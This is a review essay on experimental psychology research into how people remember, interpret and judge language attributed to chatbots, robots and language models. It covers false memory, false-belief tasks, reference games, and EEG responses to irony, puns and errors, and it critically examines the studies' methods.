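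After a week, the number of false memories had hardly changed in the chatbot group but had risen in the groups with no interview and with the online form. The first memory test could have caused this rise, because it asked everyone about the false details, for example whether they had seen a robber with a tattoo. By the second test, people who had never used the chatbot could have remembered the tattoo from the first one. The difference between the groups therefore does not necessarily mean that the chatbot's false memories were unusually durable.

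In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), largely the same research group, report a later experiment with 180 people in which a chatbot slipped false details into its conversations. Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports that these details increased false memories and reduced memories of correct information. The experiment supports the finding that chatbots can distort memory, but not the idea that they distort it more than people do.

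A chatbot can also help witnesses. Shaw, Minhas and Elphick, in *Protecting Victim and Witness Statement*, found that a chatbot based on the cognitive interview, a police technique for helping witnesses remember, drew out more accurate information than the other tools they tested. *Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children* found that children recalled a staged event more accurately when a language model, rather than a person, supplied the questions used to get to know them beforehand. So friendly conversation before an interview doesn't necessarily make children's testimony worse, though Buchanan's results might seem to suggest that it does.

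### Where will Maxi look for his chocolate?

A witness may answer a leading question incorrectly by assuming that the questioner knows something, and a young child can answer a test question incorrectly because the questioner obviously knows the answer.

In a test that Wimmer and Perner published in 1983, a child hears that Maxi puts his chocolate in a green cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a blue one. The experimenter asks, "Where will Maxi look for the chocolate?" Maxi doesn't know about the move, so the correct answer is the green cupboard, but most three-year-olds choose the blue one. Psychologists have usually concluded that children this young don't understand false beliefs, or that they can't yet set aside what they know themselves.

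Baratgin and colleagues (2020), in *Pragmatics in the False-Belief Task*, suspect that many of these children have misunderstood the question. The experimenter has just told them the story, so she doesn't need them to tell her what happens in it. Children who have recently started school know that teachers also ask such questions to check whether pupils have been listening. The most noticeable event in the story is that the chocolate moved, so a child who wants to show that she followed the story will point to the blue cupboard.

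The child may also want to help Maxi, and take the question as a request to say where he can find his chocolate, which again leads her to answer "the blue cupboard". She would answer correctly if she thought the experimenter wanted to know what Maxi wrongly believes, but three-year-olds have little experience of conversations about beliefs and may not think of this reading. On this account, the child is trying to give a relevant answer, as Grice would expect, but misunderstands what the adult wants.

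Baratgin and colleagues tried to change that idea without changing the question by having a robot, NAO, ask it. They tested 62 children aged three or just over four at a French nursery school. Half heard the story from an adult, who would ask questions "like in class". The others learned that NAO knew nothing and needed them to be its teacher. Each of these children met NAO with no adult in view, while an experimenter controlled it from behind a screen. NAO pointed at a blue card and asked if it was yellow, so that the child could correct the robot. NAO then said it hadn't understood a story a man had told it, told the child the story of Maxi and asked the usual question.

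The green cupboard was chosen by 8 of 31 children (26%) with the adult and 18 of 31 (58%) with NAO. A child who hadn't seen the mother move the chocolate would also choose green, so Baratgin and colleagues used a stricter score that also required the child to say where the chocolate really was. On that score, 6 children succeeded with the adult and 14 with NAO. Both differences were reliable.

The improvement fits the pragmatic account, since a pupil who hasn't understood a story has a genuine reason to ask about it. But NAO's ignorance doesn't make clear what its question is about, and a helpful teacher might just as well tell a confused pupil where the chocolate is.

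NAO may also have made the children less sure what to say. Most children who heard the question from the adult gave the same wrong answer. If those with NAO had guessed between two cupboards, about half would have been right, and 58% is not reliably better than that. The stricter score doesn't rule out guessing either. If half the children had guessed green and three-quarters of those had then correctly said where the chocolate was, about 12 would have passed, close to the actual 14.

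Baratgin and colleagues point out that NAO tested the children's answers. When a child chose green, it replied that the chocolate must be in the blue cupboard, and only two children changed their minds. But the chocolate was in the blue cupboard, so a child who agreed with NAO could still have understood the story. A clearer check would be a version in which Maxi watches his mother move the chocolate. Children who understood the question should then choose blue, and children who were guessing would still be wrong about half the time.

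A talking robot may have made children listen more closely to the story, which could explain some of the improvement. Among children who gave the wrong answer about Maxi, 11 of 13 with NAO remembered where he had first put the chocolate, compared with 12 of 23 with the adult. Baratgin and colleagues think the adult's memory question confused children who had just named the other cupboard. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06), so it only weakly supports either explanation.

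Social pressure might matter because a child may worry about disappointing an adult but has little reason to worry about disappointing a robot pupil that mistakes blue for yellow. Correcting NAO's mistakes, which the adult did not make, could also have prepared the child to think about Maxi, who is wrong about where his chocolate is, because she had already dealt with a robot that was wrong about something she knew.

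Experiments without robots give the pragmatic account some independent support. Baratgin and colleagues report that children did better when Siegal and Beattie asked where the character would look "first", and when Hansen, before asking where the character thought the object was, told them that they and the experimenter both knew its location. These changes make the purpose of the question clearer, though Hansen's wording also reminds children that the character's view may differ from their own.

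Pragmatic accounts disagree about what children misunderstand. *What does the so called false belief task actually check* proposes that children think they are being asked what Maxi should do, not what he will do. It reports as evidence that children who failed the usual task also tended to fail a new one in which only this misreading would lead to the wrong answer. It isn't obvious why having children teach an ignorant robot would correct this misreading, since a pupil could easily ask either question.

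The experiment changed the questioner's role as well as its body, and an adult told the children in advance that NAO was ignorant. Baratgin and colleagues suggest adding a robot that plays a knowledgeable teacher. If children did as badly with that robot as with the adult, the pupil's role would be the likely cause of the improvement. An unpublished study gives some support to this explanation. It used a different test, in which children see five asters and three tulips and say whether there are more asters or more flowers. When a puppet or a man dressed as a robot played the ignorant pupil, children did about as well as they had with NAO.

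## Ambiguous messages attributed to ChatGPT

In a reference game, a listener sees a few objects, receives one message from a small permitted set, and works out which object the speaker meant. The game avoids most of the differences in voice, movement and knowledge that complicate comparisons of robot and human interviewers. Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2024) used such a game in *Capable but not cooperative?* to test whether people infer as much from an ambiguous message when they think it came from ChatGPT as when they think it came from another adult.

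People solve similar puzzles in ordinary conversation. Suppose two women in a photograph wear glasses, and one also wears a hat. If the photographer says that his sister is "the one with glasses", a listener can guess that he means the woman without the hat, because he could have identified the other woman by mentioning her hat. This guess relies on the maxim of quantity.

### How many points for the square

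One display contained a red square, a red circle and a third object that was neither red nor a circle, along with the message "red". Participants knew that the speaker could send only four messages: "red", "green", "circle" and "triangle". They divided 100 points among the three objects to show how likely they thought it was that the speaker meant each one. "Red" literally fits both red objects, but the square is the better guess. A speaker who meant the circle could have sent "circle", which fits nothing else in the display, while "red" was the only true message for the square.

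How many points the square deserves depends on what the listener assumes about the speaker. The next three figures are an illustration with simple settings, not the researchers' own model. If the speaker was equally likely to mean any of the objects, Bayes' theorem gives

$$p(\text{square} \mid \text{“red”}) = \frac{p(\text{“red”} \mid \text{square})}{p(\text{“red”} \mid \text{square}) + p(\text{“red”} \mid \text{circle})}$$

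- A literal listener ignores how the speaker chose the message and considers only which objects are red. There are two, so the square gets 50 points.
- Another listener assumes that the speaker picks a true message at random. Only "red" is true of the square, so the speaker is certain to send it for the square. Both "red" and "circle" are true of the circle, so the speaker sends "red" for the circle half the time. The square gets 1/(1 + 1/2), or 67 points.
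- A listener in a rational speech act model, which describes conversation as a speaker and a listener reasoning about each other, assumes that the speaker prefers messages a literal listener would understand. If the speaker means the circle, "red" would lead a literal listener to it with probability 1/2 and "circle" with probability 1. In the simplest version, with the speaker's "rationality" set to 1 and no message costing more effort than another, the speaker sends messages in proportion to these numbers. That makes "red" the message for the circle a third of the time, and the square gets 1/(1 + 1/3), or 75 points.

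With the rationality set to 2, the last figure rises to 83, and it approaches 100 as the setting increases.

Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2025), in *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, propose a model of a listener who is unsure what kind of speaker sent the message. The listener gives a weight of λ to a speaker who always chooses the best message, and the remaining weight to one who picks any true message at random. For this display, their model works out to

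$$\text{points for the square} = \frac{200}{3 - \lambda}$$

The square gets 67 points when λ is 0, 80 when it is 0.5 and 100 when it is 1. So even a listener with no faith in the speaker's skill should give the square 67 points, as long as the speaker tells the truth. A score near 50 suggests that the listener did not reason about the speaker's choice at all.

The one exception is a speaker who always names a colour when possible. Such a speaker is equally likely to say "red" for the square and the circle, so 50 is the right score. But that speaker would call a red circle "red", so when the message is "circle" and the display contains a red circle and a blue one, the speaker must mean the blue one. People who assumed a preference for colour would therefore have scored much higher on shape messages than on colour messages, but Mayn and colleagues found no reliable difference.

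### An adult or a four-year-old

Before they tested ChatGPT, Mayn and colleagues used the game to compare human speakers. They told some participants that an adult in an earlier study had sent the messages, and others that a four-year-old at a local kindergarten had. In the first experiment, with 79 people, the better guess (the square in the example) got about 71 points on average when people thought the sender was an adult and about 57 when they thought it was a child.

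This result was hard to interpret because, in the cover story, the children had sent their messages to an alien as part of a game. Participants may have doubted that anyone would talk to an alien in the usual way. After the ChatGPT study, Mayn and colleagues ran a second experiment with 160 people, leaving out the alien and showing a photograph of a child instead. The average for the adult was still about 71, but the average for the child rose to 62.

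The researchers also tried a version with neither the alien nor the photograph. The child's score was again lower, but the difference was small and could have been due to chance. Telling people that a child sent the messages may not be enough to make them think about how a child would choose.

At the end of each experiment, participants explained one of their answers. Those who doubted the adult tended to suggest that the person had rushed or missed something, while those who doubted the child questioned whether a four-year-old could reason that way. Some left 25 points for the other object because they saw a 25% chance that the child had not reasoned it through. In the researchers' model, that much doubt justifies only 11 points, because even a child who chose at random would have sent "circle" half the time if they meant the circle.

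Many people did not make the inference even when they thought the speaker was an adult. In the second experiment, 33 of the 80 people in the adult group said they had guessed between the two matching objects. They probably had not worked out the puzzle themselves, since they are unlikely to have thought that an adult couldn't choose a clear message. The scores therefore depend on people's reasoning as well as their beliefs about the speaker. In her dissertation, *The Dynamics of Pragmatics*, Mayn (2026) reports that people with better logical reasoning and a better understanding of other people's mental states did better in reference games, but she found no evidence that working memory mattered.

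### The same game with ChatGPT

In November 2023, the researchers gave the game to 40 native English speakers and told them that ChatGPT had chosen the messages. Participants first read a short description of ChatGPT and saw its answer to a question about which desserts to try in Paris. Because ChatGPT 3.5 accepted only text, the researchers showed participants the speaker's task both as a picture and as written instructions, and said that ChatGPT had used the written version. Participants then did three trials as the speaker, so they would understand that some messages were unavailable.

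In eight of the game's 24 trials, the message was ambiguous, but the listener could resolve it by thinking about the alternatives, as with the red square. In twelve, the message fitted only one object. In the other four, it fitted two identical objects, so the listener could only guess.

The average points below come from the eight trials that the listener could resolve, and the other two columns come from participants' explanations. The adult and child results come from the first experiment with human speakers because the researchers had not yet run the second.

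| Supposed speaker | Average points for the better guess | Explained the inference | Said they guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 70.8 | 17 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| ChatGPT | 60.4 | 11 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Four-year-old | 56.8 | 6 of 40 | 23 of 40 |

When the message fitted only one object, participants gave that object nearly all their points, whoever they thought the speaker was. They trusted ChatGPT to name a colour or shape correctly, but they were less sure than with an adult that it had chosen the message to rule out another object.

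Mayn and colleagues concluded that people interpret ChatGPT's messages less pragmatically than an adult's but somewhat more pragmatically than a four-year-old's. In her dissertation, Mayn compared the same ChatGPT group with the groups from the second experiment, without the alien, and only the difference from the adult remained. The child's average of 62.2 was slightly higher than ChatGPT's, but not reliably so.

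Mayn also improved the analysis by allowing for the possibility that some people find ambiguous messages much harder than others do. Ignoring this possibility, as the original analysis did, can make a difference between groups look more certain than it is. The contrast with the adult remained in the new analysis. Her estimates imply that the gap between the adult and ChatGPT was about 8.5 points larger for ambiguous messages than for clear ones, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to 15.

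The lower average could mean that fewer people made the inference or that people made it less firmly, and there is some evidence of both. Four more people said they had guessed when the speaker was ChatGPT than when it was the adult, but a difference that small could easily be chance. Participants who explained the inference correctly gave the better guess fewer points when they thought ChatGPT was the speaker. Three others worked out the inference but said they doubted that ChatGPT had done the same.

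A rough calculation suggests that weaker inferences account for most of the gap. If everyone who said they guessed gave the better object 50 points, the others gave it an average of about 71 with ChatGPT and about 85 with the adult. This is consistent with people treating ChatGPT as a less reliable speaker. However, six people in the ChatGPT group gave neither kind of explanation and expressed no doubts about ChatGPT's reasoning, and they may have lowered the average for some other reason.

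### High marks for ability

After the game, participants saw a display that included a green triangle and a blue triangle, and described how they thought ChatGPT, as the speaker, would choose a message to identify the green one. "Green" is better than "triangle", because "triangle" fits two objects. Of the 40 participants, 25 described a process of elimination that would lead ChatGPT to the clearer message. Others, including one who wrote that "ChatGPT is a master at this", were confident but gave no details.

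The researchers then explained why "green" was the better choice and asked how likely ChatGPT was to be capable of this kind of reasoning. The average answer was 4.05 on a scale from 1 to 5. People who rated ChatGPT's ability highly had not made stronger inferences in the game. Most of those who gave it a 5 had given the better guess very few points.

The order of the tasks may explain part of this mismatch. A participant who hadn't worked out the puzzle during the game could learn the solution from the researchers' explanation and then decide that ChatGPT would find it easy. Mayn and colleagues think this probably contributed to the high ratings. The task order can't explain why 25 people described the process of elimination before they read the explanation, but the puzzle is also easier from the speaker's side. A speaker who has to identify the green triangle can see that "triangle" fits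 two objects, whereas a listener who reads "red" has to think of a message that the speaker didn't send.

The researchers also did not report a similar rating for the adult or the child, so ChatGPT's 4.05 can't be compared with a rating for a human. If people would have given an adult 4.8, 4.05 is fairly low, and they may have made weaker inferences because they thought ChatGPT was less competent. If they would have given an adult about 4, a difference in perceived ability is a less likely explanation for the weaker inferences.

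### Able to help but not expected to

People may have thought that ChatGPT could choose the clearest message but not expected it to do so. Mayn and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation, and the title of the 2024 paper also suggests it. The distinction is like that between a shop assistant who doesn't know where the batteries are and one who knows but won't make the effort to say.

If a listener treated ChatGPT as an unhelpful speaker that sends any true message, the right score would be 67, not 50. So the people who scored close to 50 don't seem to have been reasoning about such a speaker.

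But another of Mayn's experiments shows that people don't necessarily draw this conclusion when they think a message was random. She told participants that the messages came from a simple program called basic_message_picker, which picked at random from the true messages. Most people still interpreted the messages literally, and encouraging them to consider all the possible messages did not help. So a score near 50 in the ChatGPT experiment could come from someone who never thought about how ChatGPT chose the message, or from someone who decided that ChatGPT had chosen carelessly and saw no reason to think further.

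In principle, a user who knows a program's rule can work out what its messages indicate, even if the program has no intentions. Mayn's participants knew the rule but mostly did not use it. She suggests that people find it natural to reason about what a speaker intends, but not about how likely each alternative message was when nobody intended anything.

This rule gave only a weak clue, however, because it made "red" just twice as likely for the square as for the circle. People might do better with a stricter rule, such as always printing "all" for a complete backup.

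Mayn and colleagues suggest that motivation may matter too. Working out what a speaker meant takes effort, and people may be more willing to make that effort for another person, whose reasoning they can imagine by thinking about their own. If so, they could infer less from ChatGPT even without an opinion about whether it would try to help.

The experiment can't separate a lack of effort from an expectation that ChatGPT would be unhelpful. The researchers asked participants what ChatGPT was capable of, but not what it was likely to do. Asking how often it would choose the clearest message would have tested the idea in the title more directly.

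### How people adapt to computer partners

In other experiments, people sometimes adapt to a computer more than to a person and sometimes less. *Talking to…uh…um…Machines* (2025) cites evidence that users choose their words to suit a machine, but sometimes use wording that suits themselves better than their partner. These experiments can help test whether people doubt a machine's ability or its willingness to cooperate.

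Branigan and colleagues (2011) studied how often people repeat a partner's choice of words. For example, someone who normally says "sofa" might say "couch" after a partner does. According to Mayn and colleagues, participants repeated words more often with a computer than with a person, and more often with an older computer than with a newer one. They probably did so because they thought the computer, especially the older one, had limited abilities.

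This supports the idea that people adjust to a machine's perceived competence, but it doesn't show whether they think the machine is cooperative. Someone who believes that a program recognises only the word "couch" has reason to use that word whether or not the program seems cooperative. The participants also chose words for a computer to understand, whereas the people in the ChatGPT experiment interpreted words that a computer had supposedly chosen.

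Experiments on how people interpret "left" and "right" are closer to the ChatGPT experiment, because the participant is the listener. Loy and Demberg (2023), in *Perspective Taking Reflects Beliefs About Partner Sophistication*, describe one by Duran, Dale and Kreuz (2011). Participants heard recorded requests such as "give me the folder on the right" and chose between two identical objects on a table. If the speaker was sitting opposite, the speaker's right was the participant's left. More participants adopted the speaker's viewpoint when they thought the speaker was a simulated computer than when they thought it was a person. Duran and colleagues concluded that people try harder to avoid a misunderstanding when they think their partner is less able to.

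Earlier studies of people giving directions to robots had similar results. In a 2006 study, participants described locations almost entirely from the robot's viewpoint, and some got up from their chairs to face the same way as the robot. More recent studies have had mixed results, and in some, people were less likely to adopt a robot's viewpoint than a person's.

Loy and Demberg tested listeners again and got the opposite result to Duran's. Their participants relied on their own viewpoint more when the speaker was a computer than when it was a person, and more when the computer looked modern and capable than when it looked outdated. Loy and Demberg think that expectations have changed and that people now leave more of the work of avoiding misunderstandings to a computer.

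If so, people expected a modern computer to be both able and willing to describe the table from their side. That counts against the idea that people generally see machines as capable but uncooperative. Mayn and colleagues point out that people may assume programmers have built this ability into software for a spatial task, whereas ChatGPT had to work out what to do in the reference game. They also think the two viewpoints at a table are more obvious than the messages a speaker could have sent.

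People's willingness to make an effort seems to depend partly on how much help they think their partner needs. They made more effort for an outdated computer than for a modern one, and Duran's participants made more effort for a computer than for a person. A general reluctance to make an effort for machines doesn't explain these results, but it could explain why people took the easier option when they relied on their own viewpoint with the computer in Loy and Demberg's experiments and when they interpreted ChatGPT's messages more literally.

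Peña and colleagues (2023) provide the best evidence that expectations about cooperation matter. Their participants described objects in a grid so that a partner could find them. According to Mayn and colleagues, participants were more likely to consider what their partner could see when the partner was a person than when it was a computer. This difference disappeared when the researchers emphasised that the computer was a collaborator with the same goal and was separate from the system running the experiment. The team's announcement, *IJHCS article published!* (2023), attributes the difference to whether people see the computer more as a tool or as a conversational partner.

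The new description didn't suggest that the computer was better at understanding language, so perceived skill can't easily explain the change in behaviour. But the description may have changed what participants thought the computer could see. They could reasonably have assumed that the system running the experiment could see everything on the screen, so they didn't need to consider its viewpoint. Learning that their partner was a separate system would have given them a reason to consider it, even if they already expected the computer to cooperate. A clearer test would describe the computer as separate in both conditions and mention the shared goal in only one.

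Mayn and colleagues suggest a similar experiment for ChatGPT, in which its messages would appear to arrive in real time or to address the participant directly. If people then inferred as much from ChatGPT's messages as from an adult's, doubts about its ability would probably not explain the original gap. Mayn's dissertation still lists this as a future experiment.

### Separate groups and new users

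The ChatGPT experiment resembles a source-label design, but the researchers recruited the ChatGPT group separately and compared it with groups from their other experiments. They did not randomly assign people to ChatGPT or a human speaker. Scores in the game depend on how well people reason, so a group that happened to include more good reasoners would score higher whoever the speaker was.

This is less of a concern because the two adult groups, which were also recruited separately, had almost identical averages of 70.8 and 70.7. Such close agreement would be unlikely if the mix of people varied a lot between groups. Still, the ChatGPT result comes from a single group of 40, and another group could produce a different average.

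The participants also had little experience with ChatGPT. On average, they rated their experience at 2.08 out of 5 and their knowledge of machine learning and language technology at 1.33. In late 2023, some of them had to rely on the short description and the example about desserts to imagine how ChatGPT would choose a message. People who now use much more capable chatbots every day may have different expectations.

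Mayn's experiments with other speakers suggest that people can change their expectations quickly. In one, participants played a reference game with two speakers, one of whom chose messages more skilfully. During the game, the participants became more confident in their interpretations of that speaker's messages and less confident in their interpretations of the other's.

In another experiment, participants built structures from blocks by following written instructions from two speakers. One speaker left out only details that participants could work out, while the other sometimes left out details they could not reliably infer. Participants again became more confident with the first speaker and less confident with the second, although some did not adapt at all.

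Regular chatbot users have had similar opportunities to learn how to interpret missing details. Someone whose chatbot has often left out important steps in a recipe may infer less from an omission than a new user would, while someone who has found its recipes complete may infer more.

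## Irony, puns and errors attributed to AI

A woman says that she ate fried chicken all day, and her friend replies, "You eat so healthily!" The praise is plainly false. He may have misheard her, or he may be teasing her, knowing that the praise is false and expecting her to realise that he knows. If he is teasing, he has openly broken the maxim of quality, and she looks for something else that he could mean.

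Irony is a harder test for a machine than the reference game. In that game, people inferred less from ChatGPT's messages than from an adult's, but they had no reason to doubt that the messages were true. A user who knows a backup program's rules can read its "some" as a driver reads a fuel gauge. But if the gauge shows "full" when the tank is empty, the driver concludes that it is broken rather than looking for an intended meaning. To recognise irony, a listener has to believe that the speaker knows the facts and is saying the opposite on purpose. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called explaining behaviour by attributing beliefs and aims the intentional stance.

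In an early study by Utsumi, Watanabe and Wakayama, people rated irony from a simple computer system about as ironic and as intentional as irony from a person. To explain this result, Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, suggest that people might hear irony from a chatbot because they think its programmers made it sarcastic.

### What brain responses can show

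Rao and colleagues asked people how they interpreted remarks like the one about fried chicken, and recorded their brain activity as they read. Electrodes on the scalp pick up tiny changes in voltage. Other activity obscures the response to any single word, so researchers align the recordings from many similar words at the moment each word appeared, then average them. The result is an event-related potential, or ERP.

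The N400 is a negative shift in the brain's electrical activity about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. It is larger when the word's meaning is unexpected, as with "moon" in "set the moon". The P600 is a positive shift that starts a little later. It often follows a grammatical error, such as "The spoilt child throw the toys", and can also follow irony. Researchers usually take it as a sign that the reader is repairing or reinterpreting the sentence.

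*Decomposition of surprisal* (2024) describes a 1998 experiment that fits this division well. Errors of meaning produced an N400, errors of grammar produced a P600, and sentences with both kinds of error produced both responses. However, *Understanding language-elicited EEG data by predicting it from a fine-tuned language model* (2019) calls a neat split between meaning and grammar controversial. *A unified information-theoretic model of EEG signatures of human language processing* (2022) instead links the N400 to how surprising a word is at first and the P600 to a discrepancy that remains after the first impression.

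Brain responses such as the P600 can show that a source label affects reading within a second, before anyone asks the reader a question. This is useful because people who have time to think about how to classify a machine's remark may report their general opinion of machines instead of how they understood the remark. But these responses can't show what a reader concluded, since a grammatical error and a sarcastic compliment can both produce a P600. A smaller P600 is also ambiguous, because the reader may have found the intended meaning easily or may not have looked for one.

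### The same remarks from a person and an AI companion

The irony experiment used a source-label design with 80 pairs of short Mandarin dialogues. In one version, the reply didn't fit what the first person had said, as with the fried chicken. In the other, the first person had eaten salad all day, and the same reply was ordinary praise. Twenty other people had given the first kind of reply an average irony rating of 6.59 out of 7, and the second kind 1.59.

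The researchers analysed data from 59 native speakers. They told 30 participants that the dialogues were between two people, and the other 29 that they were between a person and an AI companion. They said they had built the companion in their laboratory, so that participants wouldn't judge it by a product they knew. Each participant read 40 ironic dialogues, 40 literal ones and 80 neutral ones, with the reply appearing a word or two at a time.

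Afterwards, participants saw the ironic and literal dialogues again. When they thought a reply didn't fit, they classified it as irony, a misunderstanding of the first person's statement, politeness or something else. The percentages below are shares of all the ironic dialogues each group read.

| How participants read the reply | From a person | From an AI companion |
|---|---|---|
| Irony | 842 (70%) | 634 (55%) |
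| Misunderstanding | 177 (15%) | 455 (39%) |
| Politeness | 102 (9%) | 40 (3%) |

Irony was the most common reading for both the person and the AI, but it was reliably less common for the AI, and misunderstanding was reliably more common. In the researchers' model, the odds of an ironic reading were about four and a half times higher for a person than for the AI, but the data are compatible with anything from about 1.6 to 13 times.

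The count of ironic readings understates how often participants thought a reply was deliberately untrue, because someone who praises a bad diet to be polite also knows that the praise is untrue. When ironic and polite readings are combined, participants took about 79% of the human's replies and 58% of the AI's to be deliberately untrue.

Rao and colleagues had set out three possible outcomes. If people took a full intentional stance towards the AI, they would hear irony from it as often as from a person. If they took none, "misunderstanding" would be the usual reading. The results fell between these, so the researchers concluded that people take a partial intentional stance. But the 55% average could mean that everyone was somewhat reluctant to hear irony from the AI, or that some participants heard it nearly every time and others hardly ever.

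When participants read a reply as ironic, they also said whether it was sarcastic or humorous, and their answers did not differ reliably between the AI and human sources. Rao and colleagues suggest that the source mainly affects whether people think a remark is deliberate, and that once they do, they interpret an AI's irony much as they would a person's.

The researchers also acknowledge that they wrote all the dialogues themselves and that some replies may have sounded unnatural. Participants may have been willing to call an odd reply a misunderstanding when it came from an AI but reluctant to do so when it came from a person, in which case tact explains part of the gap.

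### Smaller responses to the AI's irony

The brain recordings could help here because they were made before the participants were asked to classify anything. For each group, the researchers subtracted the response to literal praise from the response to ironic praise. No N400 appeared, as is common when the context makes irony easy to recognise. The P600 difference was 0.62 microvolts for the human's replies and 0.35 for the AI's. The difference was also smaller for the AI in the P200, an earlier response that researchers associate with first noticing that something doesn't fit (0.21 microvolts for the AI, 0.50 for the human).

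Rao and colleagues conclude that people paid less attention to the mismatch when it came from the AI and put less effort into working out what it meant. They add that a response between these two, the P300, did not differ between the groups, which suggests both were equally engaged. But the margin of error for that comparison ran from about −1 to +1 microvolts, so the true difference could be several times larger than the one in the P600.

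The reported statistics also overstate the certainty of the P600 gap, so the classifications are stronger evidence. The analysis treated the reading from each of 62 electrodes on each word as a separate observation, about 260,000 in all, although readings from the same person are closely related. The model allowed people to differ in their overall voltage but not in how strongly they responded to irony. Another of the researchers' models, used to study trust in the AI group, did allow the P200 response to irony to differ between people. The margin of error on that group's response was then about seven times as large, and the response was no longer reliable.

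Before the experiment, people in the AI group had rated AI chatbots on scales such as "insincere" to "sincere" and "untrustworthy" to "trustworthy". Those who thought chatbots more sincere had smaller P200 and P600 responses to the AI's irony, and those who thought them more trustworthy had smaller P300 and P600 responses. Rao and colleagues take this to mean that a favourable view of AI makes its irony easier to understand.

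This is hard to reconcile with their main conclusion. When they compare the AI with a person, they take a smaller P600 as a sign that readers did less to recover an intended meaning, but when they compare people within the AI group, they take it to mean that readers recovered the meaning with less effort. Both can be true, but the P600 alone can't show which explanation applies to which comparison.

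Believing that an AI is sincere could also make its irony harder to recognise. A sincere speaker means what they say, so someone who thinks of the AI as sincere may take "You eat so healthily!" as honest praise, and therefore as a mistake. The smaller P600 in participants who rated AI as more sincere probably reflects easier understanding if they also chose "irony" more often, but probably not if they chose "misunderstanding" more often. The researchers compared the sincerity ratings with the brain responses but did not report how the ratings related to these choices.

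### Puns that participants knew were jokes

In a similar experiment on humour, people found puns just as funny when they thought an AI had told them. *A funny companion* (Rao, Wu and Cai, 2025) used Mandarin puns based on well-known four-character idioms. One idiom compares a heart longing for home to a flying arrow, and its first character, "return", sounds the same as "turtle". The set-up "The heart of a turtle is shaped like an arrow" therefore turns the idiom into an absurd statement about turtles. In the control version, the set-up was about longing for home, so the idiom kept its usual meaning.

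The researchers analysed data from 57 people, who thought they were exchanging messages with either a person or an AI companion. The AI group first chatted with GPT-4 for three minutes. After each set-up, participants had up to ten seconds to guess the punchline before it appeared, and then they rated the joke from 1 to 5. Puns scored higher than the control versions, by 1.94 points in the AI group and 1.63 points in the person group, but the difference between the groups was not reliable.

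These ratings can be reconciled with the irony result, and with the earlier finding that readers thought metaphors less meaningful when a program had supposedly produced them, because the researchers had told participants that their partner would be telling jokes. Nobody had to decide whether the absurd sentence about the turtle was a mistake. Once a reader knows that a line is a joke, she can enjoy the double meaning without thinking about what the teller intended, as she might with an accidental pun on a road sign.

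The brain responses did differ. Puns produced an N400 difference of 1.31 microvolts with the person and 0.26 with the AI. A later response, the late positive potential, showed the opposite pattern, with a difference of 0.27 microvolts with the person and 2.68 with the AI. Researchers associate this response with emotion and evaluation, and in this experiment it was larger for puns that participants found funnier. The analysis again treated each electrode separately, but the difference between the person and the AI in the late response was still reliable at the front of the head when the researchers averaged the electrodes across regions of the scalp (p = 0.02).

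Rao and colleagues suggest that people expected little sense from an AI, so the odd wording surprised them less, and that they then had to revise their low opinion when the pun worked. The second part is hard to reconcile with the response to the AI's puns, which grew over the session while the response to the human's puns stayed about the same. If the response to the AI's puns reflected surprise that an AI could make them, it should have faded as the puns kept coming.

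The guessing task also makes the N400 result harder to interpret. The main analysis left out trials in which participants had guessed the punchline correctly, so the response may partly reflect learning that a guess was wrong. The researchers acknowledge that people may care less about being corrected by an AI than by a person, which would reduce the N400 even if they thought about the joke in the same way.

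### Nonsense and bad grammar from a language model

The same team had already studied responses to plain errors in two experiments, in which 58 and 56 people read Mandarin sentences supposedly written by either a language model or other people. In the first experiment, some sentences contained a word that made no sense, as in "set the moon" instead of "set the clock". The N400 to these words was about half as large when participants thought a language model had written them (0.57 microvolts, against 1.13), while the P600 was nearly twice as large.

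In the second experiment, some sentences used a marker of past experience for a future event, roughly like "Tomorrow, Xiaoming ate a hamburger". These sentences produced a P600 when they were attributed to a language model but not when they were attributed to a person. The researchers think readers expect language models to get facts wrong but to write grammatically.

The evidence about grammar is weak. The difference between the two sources fell just short of statistical significance. The surprising result is that the human group showed no P600, since two earlier studies found one with the same construction. If the human group's response was low by chance, the source may have made no difference.

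The evidence about meaning is stronger, but it is not obvious why readers would expect a language model to write nonsense such as "set the moon", since language models are known for false statements that sound plausible. The researchers suggest that people extend their distrust of a model's facts to the meaning of whatever it writes. In support of this, readers who thought language models had more humanlike knowledge had a larger N400 to the nonsense words, closer to the response of the human group.

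### Three beliefs about a partner

In September 2026, two of the three researchers, Wu and Cai, proposed a general explanation for these results in *A model of rational interlocutors*. They argue that people interpret a remark by combining three beliefs about their partner.

- Identity covers things like age, gender and dialect. It determines what the partner usually means and how they usually say it. From a British speaker, "bonnet" is probably part of a car, and from an American, it is probably a hat.
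- Fidelity is how reliably the partner's words match their meaning. When a speaker with a strong foreign accent says "the mother gave the candle the daughter", listeners are more likely to assume that a "to" is missing.
- Knowledge is how likely the partner is to mean the sort of thing that a knowledgeable person would. A nonsensical remark about drug interactions is more surprising from an experienced doctor than from a first-year medical student.

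The model develops the formula that Wu and Cai used in their earlier review. For a message *m* and an utterance *u*,

$$P(m \mid u) \propto P(u \mid m;\ \text{identity, fidelity}) \times P(m;\ \text{identity, knowledge})$$

As before, the first term covers the choice of words, and the second covers what the partner was likely to mean beforehand. Knowledge enters the second term as a weight, Λ, between 0 and 1:

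$$P(m) = \Lambda \times P_{\text{knowledgeable}}(m) + (1 - \Lambda) \times P_{\text{anything}}(m)$$

With probability Λ, the partner means something a knowledgeable speaker would mean. Otherwise, the partner is equally likely to mean anything. Fidelity works similarly in the first term.

Wu and Cai argue that people see foreign speakers, children and computers as different in kind, whereas many studies rank them on a single scale of linguistic competence. Wu and Cai assumed the settings for their illustrations rather than measuring them.

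| Partner | Fidelity | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Native-speaking adult | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Adult speaking a second language | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Child | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Language model | 0.97 | 0.25 |

On this account, people are less surprised by "set the moon" from a language model because they doubt its knowledge, and they notice its bad grammar because they trust its wording.

### How low knowledge favours "error" over "irony"

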